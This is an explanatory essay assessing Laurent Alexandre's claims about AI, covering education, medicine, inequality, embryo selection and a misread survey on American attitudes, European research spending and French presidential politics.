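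*Le sentiment d'être sur-diplômé chez les jeunes*, a note by Martinez for the research centre Cepremap (2026), tests a claim critics of long degrees often make, that graduates end up in jobs beneath them. Among 7,342 young people in work, long degrees usually led to jobs in the field studied and to higher positions. Those who felt overqualified mostly worked outside their field or in a lower occupational category. The study leaves out the unemployed and relies on people's own judgement of their jobs, but it found no sign that long degrees were useless.

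Alexandre has a better case when he says that learning should not stop at 22. Céreq (2026), a public research centre on training and employment, followed young people who had left education in 2017. One in five gained a new diploma or professional qualification within six years, and this often improved their access to jobs, though the benefits varied a great deal with the person's path. But these people came back for recognised qualifications, which suggests that employers still want proof of what someone has learned.

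He also has a point about who goes to university. Marianne's *Tout le monde critique Parcoursup* (2026) describes massive failure in the first year of higher education, though it rejects the idea that universities are a factory for the unemployed. Thierry Coulhon, a former head of the agency that evaluates French universities, opposes sending a whole age group to university. But the magazine blames a system that steers too few students towards vocational courses, while Alexandre blames the students' lack of intelligence and courage. If Marianne is right, the remedy is better guidance and more vocational training, and few of these students would gain from founding a start-up.

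### Medical studies

Alexandre gives the same advice about his own profession. "If I were young today, I would not study medicine," he told The Brussels Times. In a draft of *Ne faites plus d'études* that he showed the newspaper, he called the ten years it takes to train a general practitioner a waste of a digital decade. He argued that ChatGPT is four times better than doctors at diagnosis, and that Europe is training too many doctors, who will end up downgraded and badly paid. He expects that by 2035 regulations will require AI to validate every medical diagnosis.

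The article cites no study for "four times", and any such ratio depends heavily on which cases the researchers choose and whether the doctors may look things up. Alexandre was more careful in the 2026 podcast, where he said AI already treats patients better than doctors in certain fields. He was also a guest on Super Docteurs' *1/2 Les médecins sont-ils déjà condamnés par l'IA*, a podcast episode for a medical audience on whether AI has already doomed doctors.

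Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job, even if Alexandre is right about it. People still have to examine patients and operate on them, because robots lag well behind chatbots. The Brussels Times also objected that a good diagnosis begins with trust. If many students follow Alexandre's advice and he turns out to be 15 years early, the resulting shortage of doctors will last at least as long as it takes to train new ones.

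### Reforming school instead

On schools, Alexandre sounded more conciliatory by November 2026. In Atlantico's *L'IA peut-elle sauver l'école, les profs et les élèves* (2026), he and Virginie Martin, a professor at KEDGE Business School, discussed a call for a new way of learning by Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind. Both refused to treat school and AI as opposed. Alexandre called AI the best teacher in the world, provided that schools demand more of their pupils. Martin saw a chance to move away from uniform teaching and reinvent the teacher's job. Alexandre's condition partly answers Rey's objection, because a pupil who hands an exercise to a machine is doing less work.

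Martin starts from the same premise as Alexandre but does not conclude that students should stop studying. In Atlantico's *Voilà comment l'IA pourrait être une chance pour l'enseignement* (2025), she and Marcel Saucet argued that if intelligence becomes free, a degree can no longer be the only mark of distinction and should instead record a person's individual intellectual path. Hassabis also defends degrees. Developpez.com's *Demis Hassabis, PDG de Google DeepMind, estime que les diplômes en informatique* reports that he considers science and computing indispensable because people trained in them use AI far more effectively, and that he wants more philosophy and economics too. His support for long technical studies is awkward for Alexandre because Hassabis has a strong commercial incentive to talk up AI's abilities.

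Chudeau and Calvez also support reform. In their report, they call for schools to teach children how to use and understand AI, stronger in-service training for teachers, AI training throughout adult life, clearer funding, and fair access to the tools for teachers, pupils and students. Most of this matches what Alexandre proposed in 2023. But they also take up Rey's concerns, asking schools to take the documented harms of screens into account when they introduce AI. In his foreword, Chudeau asks what will become of effort and the formation of judgement. He names no one in either camp when he summarises what the pessimists and optimists told the hearings.

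## What does he say about inequality and political power, and what do critics answer?

Most of Alexandre's politics follows from his belief that machine intelligence is becoming almost free. He fears a society divided between people who master AI and people it makes redundant. He rejects a universal income as the remedy and blames French leaders for not seeing the danger. The worry about inequality is serious, but his own figures undermine the way he ties it to IQ. He also misread the one survey he cited on eugenics.

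### "Gods and useless"

In the 2023 edition of *La guerre des intelligences*, as Agence Europe quotes it, Alexandre contrasts AI with biological intelligence, which is rare, slow to produce and extremely expensive. He concludes that this difference automatically leads to a "cognitive crisis". At the Paris colloquium in June 2023, he described the outcome with an image from *Homo Deus*, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which gods control AI and useless people are left to their fate.

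Alexandre fears this society, but he called it hypothetical and said the French must mobilise to prevent it. He does predict pressure towards it, as employers stop paying for slow human work. The moderator had just given the example of IBM, whose head had frozen hiring for administrative jobs because he expected AI to replace 30% of the 26,000 people in them, or about 7,800. Alexandre recommended training everybody, at every age, to work with AI.

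It is less clear who the gods would be. Alexandre often writes as if IQ would determine this, but he had already ranked GPT-4's IQ above that of nearly everyone in France. If people must be more intelligent than the machine to stay useful, nearly all engineers and surgeons are as useless as everyone else, despite their high IQs. The winners would then be whoever owns the machines. He comes close to this view when he writes that controlling ChatGPT gives OpenAI and Microsoft "a huge amount of power".

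Olivier Rey, his opponent at the colloquium, doubted that intelligence would concentrate at the top. Rey sits on the scientific council of Naval Group, which builds France's nuclear submarines. He said that in the Cherbourg yard some people work at consoles with AI, while boilermakers use sledgehammers to finish the curve of steel plates to the millimetre. He thought it dangerous to treat such workers as if they only carried out orders and had nothing in their heads. His example is a good one while robots remain clumsy, but they may soon improve.

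### Universal income

Alexandre opposed a universal income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not, as firmly in 2023 as he had before parliament in 2017. According to the proceedings published by the Fondation Patriots for Europe, he said Sam Altman and Silicon Valley planned to put everyone less intelligent than GPT-5 on such an income. He called this a "political nightmare" in which people would go straight from school onto the payment and stay on it until they entered a care home.

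That describes a pension for redundant workers, which differs somewhat from a universal income. A payment that everyone receives does not stop anybody from training or working, so a country could also have the education programme he wants. A stronger argument for his side is that people whose work nobody needs would have less power, because they cannot strike and would depend on whoever funds the payment.

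But Alexandre needs some answer for people whom training does not help, and there would be many of them if using AI well is as hard as he says. Raphaël Glucksmann, the candidate of the Socialist Party and Place publique in the 2027 presidential election, has proposed part of an answer. LCP's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), an account of the candidates' December debate on AI, reports that Glucksmann wants AI and robots to help fund the welfare system. Unlike raising everyone's IQ, this would at least address ownership.

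### Control over what people believe

Alexandre also expects AI to change politics by shaping opinion. He argues in his book that chatbots will structure human thought far more than search engines did, and could produce the equivalent of the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *1984*. He objects to governments asking platforms to police themselves, which he thinks makes Mark Zuckerberg editor-in-chief of the world. He wants journalists and new professions to help citizens tell what is real.

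Rey shared the concern but framed it in partisan terms. He said that ChatGPT answered a political questionnaire, which he did not name, like a mainstream Californian liberal, and that in France it would probably vote for Emmanuel Macron or the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon. A company can change such leanings from one model to the next, which is a reason to worry more about who controls the model than about how it leans now.

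The book describes three political futures. In the first, voters elect a party that promises to put everything back as it was. In the second, rival countries and religious or ethnic groups race to enhance their members' brains. The third is a dictatorship over minds, run by technology companies, autocrats or eventually a self-aware AI. Jehin, who reviewed the book, notes that these futures are not mutually exclusive.

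### Heredity and neuro-augmentation

Neuro-augmentation means raising human intelligence with brain implants or by selecting or editing embryos. Selecting or editing embryos for intelligence makes sense only if genes explain a good part of the differences in IQ. Axel Kahn and other researchers attacked Alexandre on that subject in 2018.

Geneticists measure the share with heritability, which in its broad form is

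H² = V(G) / V(P),

where V(P) is the variance of test scores in a population and V(G) is the part of it that comes from genetic differences. Twin studies usually put the figure for adult IQ at half or more, so genes clearly matter. But heritability describes differences within one population in one environment. It does not give the share of any person's intelligence that comes from their genes, nor does it set a limit on what better conditions can do. Height is even more heritable than IQ, yet the French have grown by about ten centimetres since the late nineteenth century.

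High heritability doesn't make selection powerful either. Clinics that offer it compute a polygenic index for each embryo, a sum of the small estimated effects of a great many DNA variants. The expected gain from choosing the best embryo is roughly

gain ≈ 15 × √(R² / 2) × m,

where R² is the share of IQ variation that the index predicts, halved because the embryos are siblings, and m is the average lead of the best embryo in standard deviations. Suppose the index predicts 10% of the variation and the parents have ten usable embryos, for which m is 1.54. The gain is then about five IQ points. At the pace Alexandre claimed for ChatGPT in 2023, the model would gain as much in less than two months. A child selected as an embryo in 2027 would also not turn 18 until about 2045, long after the superintelligence he expects by 2032.

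Alexandre's position on augmentation is unclear. In his 2017 book, he warned that people would need a much higher IQ from the 2030s. Jehin found that in the enlarged 2023 edition Alexandre seemed to prefer genetic selection to implants, at least for the moment, while admitting the ethical problems. Yet in June 2023 Alexandre told the colloquium that neuro-augmentation was "not a viable solution" for the future of humanity, and in the same talk he said that the arrival of superintelligence would justify using the implants made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink.

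These statements are consistent if he sees augmentation as a last resort, bad in itself but necessary once superintelligence arrives. He expects superintelligence within a few years, though, so he would think augmentation necessary soon. He may also have adapted his message to his hosts, a party with many bioconservative supporters, who oppose using technology to remake human beings. Some of the wording may come from the foundation's editors.

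According to the book, augmentation would create an "ultra-egalitarian society" by removing differences in ability, and levelling cognitive inequality should be the state's obsession. Evidence on who wants the technology suggests it could instead widen inequality, at least where parents have to pay. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* that Americans with a bachelor's degree were more willing than others to select an embryo for educational success. The researchers warn that such gains could accumulate in the same families over generations, as wealth does. Free screening for all would not fully solve this, because the genetic indexes used in screening predict less well for people without European ancestry.

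The market for embryo selection is still small. The survey article *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* mentions a few American companies that screen embryos, most of them only for medical traits, and a start-up, Heliospect, that was reportedly preparing to offer selection for IQ and height.

### Did Americans turn to eugenics after ChatGPT?

Alexandre told the colloquium that America had swung massively towards eugenics since ChatGPT's release. As evidence, he said that 38% of Americans favoured choosing a baby by its genes so that it could enter a good university, and that 28% wanted to modify its DNA. He credited these figures to the journal Science. They come from the study by Meyer and colleagues, but the study cannot support his claim.

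The researchers surveyed 6,823 people and randomly assigned each to one of three services: embryo screening, gene editing, or a course for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Respondents stated how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to use the service to improve their child's chance of attending a top-100 college. They had to assume that it was free and would raise that chance from 3% to 5%. For the two genetic services, they also had to assume that the service was safe and that they were already having IVF.

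| Service | No moral objection | Average likelihood of use | More than 50% likely to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| Embryo screening | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% |

Alexandre's figures, in the last column, are for people who would probably accept a free and safe extra during a treatment they were already having. That is quite different from wanting to redesign a baby.

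The dates are a worse problem, because respondents answered in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Science published the paper in February 2023, and Alexandre presumably mistook the publication date for the survey date. Even a later survey would not have shown a swing on its own, because researchers have to put the same question to comparable samples before and after the release.

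Small changes in wording matter too. Respondents who read that nine in ten people used the service were four to five points more willing to use it than those who read that one in ten did.

In a survey from the right period, *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) found high approval alongside serious concern about the effects on society. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the main survey ran from March to July 2023, and 72% approved of screening in general. But support for selecting traits rather than health was only 30 to 36%, according to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the field. In a second sample, approval was lower when people read about the possible harms first. The main survey's questions differ too much from those of 2022 to show a trend.

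A more modest claim would have been fair. Meyer and colleagues argue that it would be unwise to dismiss interest in screening as fringe, and they note how quickly Americans accepted IVF. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they also acknowledge that quick answers about an unfamiliar technology are no substitute for considered judgement.

### European decline

Alexandre's argument about Europe is simpler and mostly stronger. He told the colloquium that France spends 2.2% of its national income on research, compared with 3.1% in Germany and the United States and 4 to 5% in South Korea and Israel. The French and German figures were about right for the time, but he understated the American one. Matching Germany would cost France roughly 25 billion euros a year. But these figures cover all research, so a country could raise them considerably without building any AI models.

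Alexandre said that a very good AI specialist at a French public research institute earned less than 4,000 euros a month, while the top French experts on language models made at least a million euros a year. He estimated that a fifth of the world's 50 best specialists in the field were French, and concluded that the country's problem was keeping them. He gave no source for that ranking, but he could point to Mistral AI, a French start-up that had just raised 105 million euros.

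His conclusions go much further than the numbers support. He says France will be "the Zimbabwe of 2080" if it misses out on AI, and he called it a certainty that California and China would crush a country without enthusiasm for science and progress. His book describes Europe as the main course on the menu of the knowledge economy's winners, as Africa was in the nineteenth century. But a rich country can fall well behind in one technology without becoming poor if it can buy what others make, so dependence on those suppliers is a more plausible danger than poverty.

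Jehin also objected to the book's claim that it is obsolete for the state to concentrate on justice and defence. He asked who would then look after justice and defence, since a country that uses robots for the job must still buy or build the machines, command them and keep them up to date.

### The Rassemblement National and the left

The June 2023 colloquium was an event of the Rassemblement National (RN), the far-right party of Marine Le Pen and Jordan Bardella. Bardella gave the closing speech. A foundation from the RN's European political family hosted the colloquium, and it receives part of its funding from the European Parliament.

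Alexandre told his hosts that, contrary to what people might think, the RN was the party that thought most about AI. The foundation's introduction recalls that in a 2019 column for L'Express he had called Le Pen the party leader with the most advanced thinking on biotechnology and cognitive science. In 2023 his evidence was that Bardella had raised his hand when Alexandre asked who used GPT-4 every day. This is thin evidence, and a guest's compliments at a party's own event carry less weight. He also warned against a "great cognitive replacement" by machines. He said he did not mean the ethnic one, but the phrase still echoes a far-right conspiracy theory about immigration.

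He was much harsher on everyone else. He said the left had turned against science under the influence of "green ayatollahs" like the ecologist deputy Sandrine Rousseau, who, he said, wanted to take France back five centuries. He also said that the left feared AI because rapid growth would prove its theories wrong, and that Macron's supporters avoided the subject because they feared a repeat of the yellow-vest protests that began in 2018. He offered no evidence for either motive.

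The description of the left fits poorly with what its leaders said three years later. On 25 September 2026, politicians from the main parties debated AI in Marseille. According to Regards' *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer*, Manuel Bompard of La France Insoumise called for public investment, economic planning and research into future breakthroughs such as quantum technology. The Socialist leader Olivier Faure raised the environmental cost of data centres and proposed an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate. Both wanted more regulation than the right did, but neither man rejected technology. Regards is a left-wing magazine, though it reports the RN's proposal to specialise in fields such as robotics without mockery.

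Alexandre's contacts extend beyond this event. He wrote a book with Jean-François Copé, a politician of the traditional right, and gave interviews on AI, inequality and Europe's delay to The Progressive Post, a magazine linked to the European centre-left.

### Dismissing officials who do not understand AI

In November 2026, while promoting *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance*, Alexandre said in an interview that France must dismiss all senior officials who do not understand AI. Colombain (2026) used the demand as the interview's headline, *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*. Alexandre wanted to replace ministers, prefects, ambassadors and the rectors who run education in the regions. He said that some politicians know AI very well, while others repeat their advisers' notes, and a third group understands the stakes but finds the subject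 too frightening to raise with voters.

By then politicians were already discussing it. In October, Legouge (2026), in *Qui financera l'IA française, qui en récoltera les gains ?*, described AI as already a major campaign subject, touching jobs, pensions, sovereignty and investment. On 4 December, 134 days before the first round, five presidential candidates debated AI in Paris for nearly two hours. Loupia (2026), in *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*, reports that all five wanted "sovereign" AI for France but disagreed on taxing it and on European digital rules.

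Alexandre can still object that the politicians discussed a smaller subject than his. LCP's account begins with the size of the civil service. Bruno Retailleau, of the conservative Républicains, said that AI could free up nearly 300,000 posts. He would move half to front-line work and leave the other half unfilled as people retired. Le Pen wanted to make officials more productive without dismissing them. Glucksmann complained that his rivals were bringing up "obsessions from before AI". In Marseille, Sarah Knafo of the far-right party Reconquête had given a higher figure of 800,000 posts. These plans to do the same administrative work with fewer people do not address superintelligence, which Alexandre expects during the next president's term.

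At the December debate the former prime minister Édouard Philippe, who also wants a smaller civil service, reminded Le Pen that France does not dismiss its civil servants. The government can, however, remove prefects, ambassadors and rectors from their posts at will, though they usually keep their civil-service status. A new president could therefore carry out much of Alexandre's purge within weeks.

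It would be hard to decide whom to remove, because Alexandre has proposed no test of understanding. Daily use of a chatbot, the sign he accepted from Bardella, would be a poor test, since an official can use ChatGPT every morning without knowing how it will affect the tax system. Without a published standard, ministers would choose whom to dismiss, and by his own account many of them do not use AI themselves.
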